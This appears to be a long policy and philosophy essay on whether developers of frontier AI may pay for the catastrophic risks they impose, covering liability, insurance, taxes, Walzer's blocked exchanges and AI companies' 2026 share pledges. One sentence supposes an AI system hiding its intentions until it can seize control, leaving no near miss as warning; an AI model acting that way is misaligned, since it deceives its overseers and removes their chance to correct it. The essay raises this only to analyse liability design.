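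Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that such lawsuits would have judges and juries who lack technical expertise write the first real standards for AI. Ball accepts that liability has a place when businesses use AI, but considers it badly suited to the development of the most advanced models. Weil replies that regulators don't know how to make these models safe either, and that liability gives the companies, which know the most, a reason to find out how or to wait.

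The scheme's main weakness is that it needs near misses. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. He told Filan that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion, so the limit would be $10 trillion, or a million deaths at $10 million each. With ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths. An AI system that hid its intentions until it could seize control might give no warning, in which case its developer would pay nothing beforehand for that risk.

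### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A company could train or release a model only after persuading an insurer to cover it. An event listing from Harvard College (2026) shows that he was still advocating this combination of insurance and punitive damages.

Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its mistakes. Trout's analysis is about when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers who inspect power plants, and it charges less safe plants more. Trout compares two possible laws for AI:

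| | Broad, shallow law | Narrow, deep law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few leading developers |
| Main risks covered | Frequent, smaller harms | Specified catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Can a company use its own insurance subsidiary? | Yes | No |

Trout expects the broad law to achieve little. The largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would have no independent reason to challenge their parents. The narrow law could do more, but insurers might refuse to sell the cover. In conversations with Trout, insurers suggested that a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6% to 10% of the amount insured each year, and that much more than $500 million might be unavailable. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual,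 an insurer owned by its customers, and would have the government threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover if they didn't.

At $10 million per life, a $2 billion policy would cover 200 deaths, and even $20 billion would cover only 2,000. Trout also doubts that the money itself would change much, and asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. The insurance would be valuable mainly because the insurer would have the expertise to inspect developers and the power to refuse them coverage.

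A later report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), covers the wider insurance market, including businesses that use AI. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030 if they share data and set common standards. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business uses, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once. For the largest disasters, the report suggests a mutual insurer for developers, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could also push developers to adopt stricter safety standards.

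Lack of insurance can stop an activity. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how tankers carrying Iranian oil lost their insurance and could no longer unload, because nearly all major oil terminals require it. But insured tankers still need the terminal's permission to enter, just as an insured reactor still needs a licence.

No private insurer can cover human extinction. Trout suggests that the government could charge developers premiums for such risks anyway and spend the money on safety, and acknowledges that these premiums would in effect be a tax.

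### When a rival will release its model anyway

A developer might accept a terrible risk because it expects a competitor to take the same risk if it waits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all human intellectual work. Whoever releases it first wins everything if it is safe, but both suffer if it isn't.

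Suppose releasing the system costs $100 billion, it has a 90% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each of the two rivals $10 trillion. The first company's expected loss from a disaster is $1 trillion whether it releases the system or waits and its rival does, so the risk of disaster doesn't affect its choice. It gains by going first if 90% of the prize exceeds the $100 billion cost, so any prize above about $111 billion is enough.

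A liability that falls only on the company releasing the system does not cancel out this way. The table shows how large the prize must be for a company to release the system under different assumptions.

| Situation | Smallest prize that leads to release |
|---|---|
| Race with no liability | $111 billion |
| Race with a $1 trillion liability if the system is unsafe | $222 billion |
| No rival; the company counts only its own losses | $1.22 trillion |
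| Somebody decides for both sides and counts both losses | $2.33 trillion |
| Race with a $20 trillion liability if the system is unsafe | $2.33 trillion |

Tan concludes that the liability should be twice the loss to each rival, because an unsafe release harms both. Tan admits that nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe, but smaller liabilities still help. In this example, a liability of $1 trillion doubles the prize needed to justify a release.

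To make sure the money is there, Tan would have companies deposit it beforehand and lose it if they release a system without an independent safety certificate. The equations, however, assume that a company pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe. If a company lost the deposit for any uncertified release, as Tan's description implies, a smaller deposit would be enough. In this example it would be $2 trillion, the expected harm to both rivals from a 10% chance of $20 trillion in losses.

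The size of the disaster has no effect in Tan's model only because each side assumes that the other will go ahead. It would matter if waiting might persuade the rival to wait as well. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study in which both sides can hold back before a race begins, and do so when the risk outweighs the advantage of going first.

Tan also recognises that a deposit may not be enough when the winner takes everything, because losing it could become "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance". Tan would therefore also make the winner share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 48% of it would raise the threshold as much as the $20 trillion liability would.

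Liability can also reduce the money available for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI system to other businesses. Making the supplier liable gives it a direct reason to invest in safety, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves them less able to invest. In one case, the supplier charges its customers more and nobody's safety spending changes.

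### Whether these charges permit the risk

These proposals would all discourage risk, but they differ in what a developer may do after paying.

| Proposal | When the developer pays | Does paying permit the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Apocalypse insurance | Before creating the risk | Yes, if the people at risk agree |
| Tax on risk | While creating the risk | No, but the taxed activity is normally lawful |
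| Weil's damages | After a near miss | No, but they work much like a price |
| Compulsory insurance | Before and during the activity | No; it is a condition that the state attaches to permission |
| Tan's deposit | On releasing a system without a certificate | Only if the state lets the company carry on after losing it |

Weil would no longer require malice for punitive damages, and he would set the amount by the expected harm. On Cooter's account, both are signs of a price rather than a penalty, despite the name. Weil told Filan that he wants a developer to be as cautious as it would be if it owned the world. Such a developer would still take a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if the likely benefits were large enough. But Weil does not want liability to replace other rules, and he recommends that any new AI regulations explicitly preserve the right to sue.

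Supporters of these charges can reasonably say that almost any price is better than none. Developers are already creating the risk, and refusing to charge them doesn't make them stop. Even a charge that is far too low gives them some reason to run another test, and governments can collect the charge without first deciding what would make the risk permissible.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, add that a tax could pay for inspectors and auditors whom governments struggle to afford. They would use taxes alongside other rules, and think taxes may be unsuitable for harms that violate people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They discuss catastrophic risk separately, as another cost that AI imposes on outsiders. But if the sleeping man has a right that nobody plays Russian roulette on him, imposing a serious risk of killing everyone should be classed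 with those violations.

A charge that developers can afford may come to seem like all they owe. Kim's experiment is somewhat reassuring about the public, but developers may conclude from a known charge that nothing worse will happen to them, as the parents in Haifa may have done. A regulator funded by the charge would also lose money if it stopped the dangerous work.

For large risks, any charge that developers can afford will be too low. The expected harm from a 1% chance of killing every American is $34 trillion. If a government charged $1 billion for that risk, developers would pay about $1 for every $34,000 of expected harm. No developer could pay the full amount, so charging it would amount to a ban.

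Charges are therefore most useful for risks that a public body has decided to tolerate, where they give developers a reason to reduce the risk below the permitted level. Above that level, a charge may still be better than nothing while governments work out how to stop the activity. In that case, the law creating the charge should specify that paying it does not authorise the activity, and should give a regulator the power to stop a developer that has paid in full.

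## Permissions that should not be for sale

The authority to grant a permission does not always include the right to sell it. A judge may acquit a defendant but may not charge for the acquittal, even if the money goes to the court and the defendant is innocent. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer tried to explain why societies keep money out of such decisions. His explanation may also apply to human extinction, though he was not writing about it.

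### What money may buy

Walzer thinks people should receive each kind of good for reasons that suit it. Patients should get medical care because they are ill, and politicians should hold office because voters chose them. Selling is a suitable way to distribute cars, restaurant meals and most other things that people want for themselves, and Walzer does not mind if some people can afford more of them than others. He objects to dominance, in which people who have one good can use it to get many others. A woman who makes a fortune from mousetraps may buy a bigger house with it. If she can also use it to get a lenient judge and a friendly senator, money has become dominant, because her skill with mousetraps is not a reason for either official to favor her.

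The mousetrap is Walzer's own example. According to *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a blogger's summary of his chapter on money, Walzer thinks it is right for entrepreneurs to profit from goods people want, as long as they don't sell votes, corner the wheat market in a drought or make cars that are death traps. In an interview, *The Free Market and Morality*, he adds that money would be harmless if it could buy only things like rare books and gourmet dinners.

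The chapter lists fourteen "blocked exchanges", which are things a society does not let money buy. Four of them bear on risk.

| Blocked exchange | Example | Connection with risk |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Citizens may not sell their votes, and officials may not sell their decisions | Officials decide which dangers everyone has to live with |
| Exemption from shared duties | Nobody may pay to avoid jury service | Someone who buys out of a dangerous duty leaves it to others |
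| Desperate exchanges | A worker may not agree to work in an illegally dangerous factory | People in great need may accept almost any risk for money |
| Criminal acts | A killer may not sell his services | Paying the killer gives him no right to harm the victim |

The ban on desperate exchanges protects people who might sell their own safety, but a global catastrophe would also kill people who had sold nothing. The ban on criminal sales applies only if the act is already a crime, and releasing a dangerous AI model may be lawful. The bans concerning political power and shared duties are more helpful here.

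### Three hundred dollars

Walzer's main example of a sale that should never have happened is the exemption from military service sold during the American Civil War. In 1863 Congress made men between 20 and 45 liable to serve in the Union army, but a drafted man could hire a substitute or pay the government $300, according to Congressional Digest's *Draft Timeline* (2004). The $300 fee was close to a year's wages for many labourers. Prologue Magazine, published by the U.S. National Archives, names the future oil magnate John D. Rockefeller among the healthy men who paid to stay at home.

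In the first draft, examiners found 88,170 men liable to serve. Of these, 52,288 paid the fee, 26,002 sent substitutes and 9,880 served in person. In July 1863, anger at the draft and the fee set off riots in New York that killed more than a hundred people. Congress repealed the fee the next year, except for religious pacifists, but still let men hire substitutes. By the end of 1865, the government had collected about $26.4 million in fees, according to *685 Series III Volume V*, part of the official war records.

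Historians disagree about whether the fee was unfair to the poor. Levine (1981) describes one view, that it was among the worst pieces of class legislation Congress ever passed. Eugene Murdock thought the fee helped poorer men, because nobody would pay a substitute more than $300 if he could pay the government $300 instead. The price of a substitute did rise, and in 1864 the New York lawyer George Templeton Strong paid $1,100 for one.

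Walzer's objection does not depend on who is right about this. He thought that citizens owed the defence of the republic to one another, and that the fee turned that duty into a private transaction. A fee of $30 would have been fairer, since more men could have paid it, but it would have left the army with fewer soldiers. If all 88,170 men had paid $300, the government would have had $26.5 million and no soldiers from the draft.

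The United States draft law of 1863 imposed a duty to serve on everyone eligible, then excused those who could pay. Paying volunteers to fight, as the country does now, is different because nobody else has a duty to face the danger they accept.

A company that pays to endanger the public would also be buying its way out of a duty that everyone else has to fulfill. In one respect its purchase is worse than Rockefeller's, because the company would create a new danger, whereas he avoided one that the war had already created.

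### Deciding for everyone

Walzer's ban on selling political power suggests an argument against selling permission to endanger everyone:

1. Deciding which serious risks a whole society will run is an exercise of political power.
2. Political power should not be for sale.
3. Someone who buys permission to endanger a whole society buys a decision of this kind.

If all three premises are true, this permission should not be for sale.

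Companies impose risks on strangers every day without governing anybody, which may make the first premise seem exaggerated. An airline, for example, endangers the people under its routes, but it operates under rules that public officials made and can tighten after a crash. A company that decided for itself how much danger to put everyone in would also be making the rules.

Walzer describes how George Pullman, who made railway cars, did something similar on a small scale in the 1880s when he built a town near Chicago for his workers. His company owned all of it and ran it without consulting the residents. Walzer argues that owning the land and buildings did not entitle Pullman to govern the people who lived there. In 1898 the Supreme Court of Illinois held that the company had no authority to own a town. Pullman's tenants could at least have moved to Chicago, an option people do not have when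 the risk is human extinction.

William Feldman (2011), in *War and Privatization*, argues that private actors may not authorise a war, because they would impose considerable risks on people who had no say, such as fellow citizens who might suffer retaliation. He distinguishes authorising a war from supplying it, which means carrying out tasks somebody else has authorised. By the same reasoning, a company might build a dangerous machine for a public body that had properly decided to run the risk, but the company could not make that decision itself.

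The first premise applies only to serious risks. Otherwise, a parliament would have to vote on even minor risks, such as those from each new kitchen appliance. The exact threshold for a serious risk is hard to define, but a substantial chance of killing everyone is well above it.

*Noxious Markets*, a chapter of the philosopher Debra Satz's *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), quotes the economist James Tobin's remark that any good second-year graduate student could prove that voluntary trade in votes would benefit both buyers and sellers. But the proof ignores the effect on everyone else. Suppose a village of 100 voters must decide whether to allow a quarry. The owner buys 51 votes for $1,000 each, and the quarry opens. He and the 51 sellers are better off in their own view. The other 49 voters breathe the same dust, although they received nothing and voted against the quarry.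 Each seller sold a share of power over the neighbours, which was not a private possession like a bicycle.

The third premise is true only if the money affects whether the company gets permission. A reactor operator may have to pay for its own inspection, but the payment doesn't affect the result. The UK Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in a 2019 case about a wind turbine in Gloucestershire. The developer had promised 4% of the turbine's turnover to local community projects, and the council counted this in favour of the application. The court cancelled the planning permission because the donation had nothing to do with the use of the land and amounted to an attempt to buy the permission. English councils may still ask a developer to pay for a new road junction if its houses would overload the old one, since that payment deals with a problem the houses cause.

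So the argument forbids selling the decision but not charging a fee for carrying it out.

### Shared meanings and a global risk

Walzer's own defence of the second premise is hard to apply to a risk that crosses borders. He thinks a society should distribute a good according to what the good means to its members. On his view, Americans should not be allowed to sell their votes because they understand a vote as an equal share in governing themselves. But the people exposed to a global catastrophe don't all belong to one society.

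The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that shared meanings could settle arguments about justice even within one country, because the people arguing often disagree about what a good means. One of his examples was medical care. Justice might require the state to give poor people some care but not everything the rich can buy. In The New York Review of Books, he also complained that Walzer offered anecdotes and historical examples instead of a principle for judging any society.

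Walzer replied that he had considered and rejected that possibility. He argued that American society had already decided to pay for some people's care out of common funds and, given what care meant to Americans, should distribute it more equally. Whether or not this argument works for medicine, it relies on a community that has made decisions together. Humanity as a whole has few institutions for doing that, and Walzer treated the political community, not the whole world, as the usual setting for justice.

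One way to rescue the argument is to look for a meaning nearly everyone shares. About 190 countries have joined the United Nations Convention against Corruption, which requires them to criminalize bribing public officials. Even many dictators punish officials who sell the state's decisions. But the convention targets officials who enrich themselves or their associates. It wouldn't stop a government from openly selling a dangerous permission and spending the money on schools.

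In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Walzer described a minimal morality that people recognise across cultures, including prohibitions on murder and tyranny. This morality might show that nobody should kill a foreigner for profit, but it helps much less in deciding who may expose her to a one-in-a-thousand risk for the sake of large benefits.

A better solution is to drop the appeal to meanings. A woman in Kenya whose life depends on a decision made in California can object that she has no influence over the people making it. Her objection would be just as good if Californians came to think of extinction risk as an ordinary product. This argument is not quite Walzer's, but it still supports his ban on buying political power.

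### Sandel on buying the right to pollute

Michael Sandel (2013) gives two other reasons for keeping some things off the market. One is unfairness. A desperately poor peasant may agree to sell a kidney, but the need for money makes the choice less than free. The other is corruption, by which Sandel means that buying and selling can damage values worth keeping. A market in children would be unfair to parents who couldn't afford to buy a child. Even if everybody could afford to, Sandel thinks putting a price on children would treat them as objects and weaken the idea that parents should love them unconditionally.

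The unfairness and corruption objections could both apply to selling permission to impose a risk. Suppose a company offers $5 billion to a country of five million people with an average income of $1,000, for permission to run a dangerous laboratory there. The offer equals a year's national income, so the government might accept a danger that a richer country would refuse. If the company dealt only with rich countries, the unfairness objection would disappear, but the corruption objection would remain, because any government that sold the permission would be treating its people's safety as a source of revenue.

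In a December 1997 essay in *The New York Times*, summarised in RealClearBooks' *Corruptions of Commodification* (2012), Sandel applied similar reasoning to pollution. The United States had insisted at the Kyoto climate conference that countries be able to trade emission rights. Sandel compared this to letting people pay to litter. He thought trading would weaken the stigma of damaging the planet, and that rich countries paying to avoid cuts would undermine the sense of common sacrifice that future agreements needed.

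Economists objected strongly to Sandel's argument. Blinder (1987), in *Hard Heads, Soft Hearts*, had already explained how emission fees and tradable licences can control pollution more cheaply than orders to each polluter. Suppose two factories must together cut 100 tonnes of pollution, and cuts cost one factory $10 a tonne and the other $50. If each has to cut 50 tonnes, the total cost is $3,000. If they can trade, the second factory can pay the first to make all the cuts, and the total cost is $1,000. The air is equally clean either way, provided it doesn't matter which factory the pollution comes from. *The Morality of Trading and Purchasing Pollution Emissions Rights* (1997), a reply to Sandel published the same month, also defended trading as a responsible way to confront global warming.

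Heutel and Kelleher compare Sandel's complaint about shared sacrifice to the objection to buying out of the Civil War draft. They think the complaint's force depends on whether the environmental policy is effective and fair, including in how it distributes income and the burdens of pollution. If it is, a polluter who pays may be doing its share. This seems right for pollution under a strict limit, because the second factory's payment produced a cut elsewhere, whereas most of the men who paid $300 to avoid the draft did not supply a soldier.

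Sandel later partly changed his mind. In *What Money Can't Buy*, he acknowledged that emitting carbon dioxide is not objectionable in itself, since everyone does it by breathing, and that the problem is emitting too much. Kim's experiment also found no sign that charging for pollution made it seem more acceptable. Sandel's essay is therefore a weak case against carbon trading, but neither point justifies selling permission for a risk that nobody should take.

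Other critics ask why Sandel wants society to decide what people may buy. Reason's *Markets vs. Morals?* notes that synagogues sell seats for the High Holy Days and argues that their members should decide whether this is disrespectful. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Money, markets and morals* adds that one nursery can fine late parents while another puts up posters appealing to their consciences, so that people find out what works. These are good objections as long as people can make their own choices. A family can join another synagogue or change nurseries, but one company's decision to run a risk of extinction would impose that risk on everybody, including those who would have chosen caution.

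A mixed review of Sandel's book in City Journal discusses first-class passengers who can skip the queue at customs. If the rich don't have to wait, they have less reason to press the government to fix the queue. A similar problem could arise with an AI disaster that some people could pay to avoid, such as a long power failure. Human extinction would also kill whoever bought permission to risk it, so the buyer has a reason to be careful, but other people still have no say in whether the risk is taken.

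### Satz on noxious markets

Debra Satz shares the concern about votes but doubts that Sandel's idea of corruption explains it. In *The Egalitarian Intuition*, in Boston Review, she observes that a religious person can buy a Bible without thinking its price expresses its worth. Buying a wedding toast may be tasteless, but a liberal society allows people to have bad taste. She is more troubled by lobbyists who buy political influence.

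In *Noxious Markets*, Satz describes four features that can make a market objectionable. A high score on even one of them may be enough.

| Feature | One of Satz's examples | Permission to endanger everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme harm to individuals | A grain market that leaves some people starving | A disaster could kill everyone exposed |
| Extreme harm to society | A market in votes | A buyer and a seller would decide for everyone else |
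| Weak knowledge or agency | Parents who sell their children's labour | Sellers would act for people who had no part in the deal |
| Extreme vulnerability | A desperately poor person who sells an asset very cheaply | This applies if the seller is desperate |

Satz's account of weak agency includes people who don't understand what they are agreeing to. A woman who has never been pregnant may not know how it will feel to give up a child she has carried for somebody else. If she is later devastated, Satz thinks her signature is not enough to justify enforcing the contract. The public knows even less about living with an AI system more capable than any person, because nobody has ever done it.

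Her account also covers people outside the transaction. When a country sells its rainforest timber, the sale affects later generations and people in other countries, who have no chance to refuse, however well the buyer and seller understand the contract.

Satz's view is easier than Walzer's to apply across borders because her central concern is whether people can deal with one another as equals, and two people can have equal standing without agreeing about what a particular good means. She says that people object to blood diamonds because the sales pay for wars, not because of what diamonds mean. Two people do not have equal standing if one can buy a decision about whether the other lives.

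However, the four features don't show that governments should always ban the sale. Satz thinks regulation is sometimes better. Extreme harm also seems to be an objection to the dangerous activity itself, since a company that got permission for free could kill just as many people.

### "If you may do it for free"

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski think many objections to markets make this mistake. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, they summarise their book *Markets without Limits* as the rule that people may do for money anything they may do for free. Nobody may sell a slave, or even give one away. Murder for hire is wrong because it is murder, and the killer would be no less guilty if he did it as a favour. Where a sale exploits somebody, Brennan and Jaworski would change its terms and keep the market.

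On their view, Walzer's list adds little about risk, because any fault lies in the risk and not in the sale. If a company may not impose a 1% chance of extinction, a permit does not make it acceptable, whether bought or free, nor does charging for a permit make an acceptable risk wrong. This is largely right, and it explains why $1,000 on the bedside table does not excuse the man with the revolver.

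Brennan and Jaworski say that to prove them wrong, a critic must find something that people may have, use or exchange for free but not for money, and then show that no redesign of the market would remove the objection to selling it.

Public decisions seem to meet the first condition. A safety commission may license a reactor without charging for the licence, but it may not license the reactor because the operator offered $1 billion. Publishing the price, offering every operator the same terms and sending the money to the treasury would not remove the objection as long as the $1 billion could change the commission's decision. The objection would disappear if the commission decided about safety first and charged afterwards, but then it would be charging a fee, not selling its decision.

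Brennan and Jaworski could answer that the commission may not license an unsafe reactor as a favour to a friend, either. On this view, the wrong is deciding for a bad reason, and money is only one of many. That seems true, but the ban on selling decisions is still useful, because a sale invites offers from anyone rich enough to make one, while friendship gives an official a reason to favour only a few people.

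Replying to Brennan and Jaworski on Cato Unbound, the political theorist Benjamin Barber gives the example of a gas company that pays landowners for the right to drill. The company may contaminate other people's water and add to global warming, and the landowners can't consent to that for them. Brennan and Jaworski can agree, since contaminating the water would be wrong even if the landowners had charged nothing. Still, the example shows that a seller's consent does little to justify a risk that falls mostly on other people.

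A ban on selling permission is most useful when nobody knows how large the risk is. Suppose one team of experts puts the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe at one in 1,000, and another puts it at one in a million. If the treasury will receive $10 billion for approving the model, even honest officials have a reason to find the second team more convincing. Forbidding the payment removes that source of bias, though officials still have to judge which team is right.

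A low price can also mislead the buyer about the danger. Brennan and Jaworski suggest that the small fine in Haifa misled parents about how much trouble they caused. A developer that paid $1 million for permission to run a catastrophic risk might similarly conclude that the government didn't think the risk was serious.

A government may accept some danger from a laboratory that studies viruses because the research could produce a vaccine. A harder objection to the ban is that the government should then accept the same danger in return for $10 billion for hospitals, if the money would save as many lives as the vaccine. One answer is that nobody can develop the vaccine without doing the research, but a company can pay for hospitals without endangering anyone. The hospitals depend on the risk only because the company offers the money on condition that it gets permission.

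A company might reply that it can't afford the hospitals unless it takes the risk, because its money will come from the dangerous technology. The public should then count that wealth among the technology's benefits, along with any new medicines. Sharing the wealth could make the arrangement fairer, as payments could for the villagers near a chemical plant, but the company would still need permission from someone entitled to give it.

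### Risks that societies do price

It is reasonable to sell some permissions to impose risk. Drivers pay for licences and insurance, and factories pay for permission to pollute. Carbon prices covered more than 40% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2021, according to a figure Heutel and Kelleher cite. Three features together seem to distinguish the risks that should not be for sale: how large the loss could be, whether people could recover from a mistake, and whether those at risk can leave.

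| Risk | Could anyone make good the worst loss? | Could society recover from a mistake? | Can people avoid the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Partly, through insurance | Yes, it can change the rules | Partly |
| Soot from one factory | Often | Usually, by cleaning up or closing it | Yes, by moving |
| A nuclear reactor | Perhaps not | Partly, though land may stay contaminated | Some can, by moving |
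| The world's total carbon emissions | No | Only slowly, and not completely | No |
| Human extinction | No | No | No |

Some risks lack the conditions that make it reasonable to charge for them. If the loss is too large, nobody can compensate the victims. If it is permanent, officials who set the price too low can't raise it after learning from the disaster. And if people can't leave, staying doesn't show that they accept the danger.

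None of these features is enough by itself to rule out selling permission. A pedestrian's death is permanent, yet we let people pay to drive, partly because a town that sees too many deaths can lower its speed limits. A small island may have only one road, so its residents can't avoid the traffic, but the harm from a crash is limited. The case against selling becomes much stronger when all three features are present.

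Climate change is the hardest case for this proposal, because governments sell carbon permits even though the world's total emissions have all three features to a considerable degree. The case against selling applies more to the limit on total emissions than to the permits. Each tonne does very little harm, and under a strict limit the permits determine only who emits it. If oil companies could pay governments to raise the limit, they would be buying a decision about how much danger everyone must live with.

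An AI model might not divide into small, safe portions as emissions do. If a single release could cause the whole catastrophe, a regulator couldn't make releases safe by selling only a few permits.

The proposal also needs a lower limit on probability, or it would cover even Häggström's example of crossing a street. The three features don't determine that limit, so somebody has to decide how large a chance must be to count, and companies that want to take the risk are badly placed to do so.

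They also don't show that every risk of this kind is forbidden. If Aaronson is right that AI might save people from other catastrophes, a body with the proper authority might have good reason to accept some danger from AI. Its permission would resemble an adoption. The law lets an agency place a child with a new family but not sell the child, much as an inalienability rule forbids selling a right. The agency may charge a family for its paperwork and home visits. If another family offers $1 million for the same child, the offer should not affect where the child goes.

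## What AI companies have pledged and whether it buys anything

Several AI companies have promised the public money or shares, though none has asked to buy permission to endanger people. When Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, it told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Eight days earlier, the company had promised 5% of its shares to a fund for the public good. Some critics suspect that such promises are meant to make the danger easier to accept.

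### The promises so far

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "Windfall Clause", under which an AI company would bind itself in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits, such as those above 1% of the world's output. That threshold would now be more than $1 trillion a year. No company was close to earning that much, so signing would have cost very little at the time. The promises of 2026 involve shares that are already worth billions, but most of them bind the companies less tightly than the clause would have.

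| Promise or proposal | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Restated in January 2026 | 80% of their own shares | Philanthropy |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants | 2026 | $1 billion | Charitable grants |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Proposed in April 2026 | Not settled | Paying the public a return on growth driven by AI |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | June 2026 | A 50% levy, paid in shares | Sharing wealth that AI companies built on other people's creative work |
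| Government stake discussed by OpenAI | Reported in July 2026 | 5% of each leading AI company | Sharing the wealth from AI |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | October 2026 | 5% of its shares, with possible additions | Donations and direct payments, for example to help workers |
| Elon Musk's promise | October 2026 | One SpaceX share for every American child | Giving shares directly to the public |

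Anthropic's fund is the most detailed of these. Under *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the 5% needed stockholder approval, and the board could add 2% each time the company's value rose by half. The fund could make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic said none of the shares would go towards lobbying or political giving.

The company has since handed over the shares. Its final prospectus, filed on November 19, records a contribution of about 847 million, according to the Japanese news report *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The company completed its initial public offering the next day at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), which makes the stake worth about $70.3 billion.

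The prospectus also allows the board to add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund once the share price passes $124.50, and again after each further rise of 50%. The price must close above the threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, so the first addition can't come before April 2027. If the price rose tenfold, it would pass five thresholds, and the fund would have received at most about 15% of the company.

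Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at about $79 billion using the latest private share price. At $83 a share, it would be worth about $112 billion. Anthropic also matches shares employees donate, and says these commitments together dedicate roughly 20% of the company to the public good.

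The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and appoints the company's board, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). The $1 billion the foundation has promised in grants is less than 1% of that stake. OpenAI has also proposed a national Public Wealth Fund, which would pay returns directly to people whether or not they own any investments. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes the proposal alongside the other companies' plans.

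By June the discussion had turned to giving shares to the government. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a version of the fund in which OpenAI would donate shares and Anthropic would stay out. A month later, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had suggested each leading AI company give 5%. President Trump liked the general idea and said that making the public partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing," according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

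Sanders's bill would require AI companies to pay a tax because, he argues, they built their systems from the work of creators in the United States and around the world. After Anthropic announced its fund, Musk promised to give one share of his rocket company, SpaceX, "to every kid in America" the following year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The country has more than 70 million children.

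### What the companies say the money is for

The companies describe these plans as ways to share the benefits of AI and help people whose work it disrupts, not as payment for the risk of a catastrophe. When Anthropic announced its fund, its main example was instability for workers. In June it had published proposals for three levels of economic disruption, which ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026) summarises. The first two levels begin when unemployment reaches 5% and 10%. Anthropic suggested basic income, public wealth funds and shared ownership only for the third, an unspecified "unprecedented" level. Under this plan, the case for sharing wealth gets stronger as people lose their jobs and doesn't depend on how likely a disaster is.

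Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* warned in 2023 that AI might create "unprecedentedly large externalities", including fundamental threats to humanity, and that laws had not caught up. Many economists would charge companies for externalities. Anthropic instead changed who controls the company by creating a trust whose members have no financial stake in it and can elect most of its directors.

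The terms of each promise are better evidence than its stated purpose of whether it buys anything, because a company could call a payment a gift and still expect something in return.

### Five questions about each promise

| | Is it in return for anything? | Does it depend on the size of the risk? | Who decides where it goes? | Can the giver withdraw it? | Can a government still forbid the activity? |
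|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | Nothing stated | No, on the share price | The board, then four managers | The shares are still inside the company | Yes |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Nothing stated | No | Each founder | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants | Nothing stated | No | The foundation | Probably, until it makes the grants | Yes |
| Public Wealth Fund or government stake | Nothing stated, but the terms are unsettled | No | Probably the government | Unsettled | Yes, but it might own shares in the company |
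| Musk's promise | Nothing stated | No | Musk chose the recipients | Probably, until he hands over the shares | Yes |
| Sanders's levy | No, it is compulsory | No, it is a flat 50% | The government | No | Yes, but it would own shares in the company |

None of the companies has publicly asked for anything in exchange. American courts usually won't enforce a promise to give money if the giver gets nothing in return, although they sometimes make an exception for charities. The founders' pledge fits this pattern, since Anthropic's filing calls it voluntary and revocable. A buyer can't keep a car and take back the money, so if the founders were buying permission, it would be odd for them to be able to revoke the pledge after getting it.

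Still, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the fund in the company's defence. In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for, among other things, dropping earlier commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei replied with a list of costly things the company had done, including delaying a model, adding strict safeguards against biological weapons and contributing 5% of its shares to the fund. The first two bear directly on how dangerous Anthropic's models are. The fund is evidence that the company will give up money, which may be a reason to trust its motives, but a generous company can still take reckless risks.

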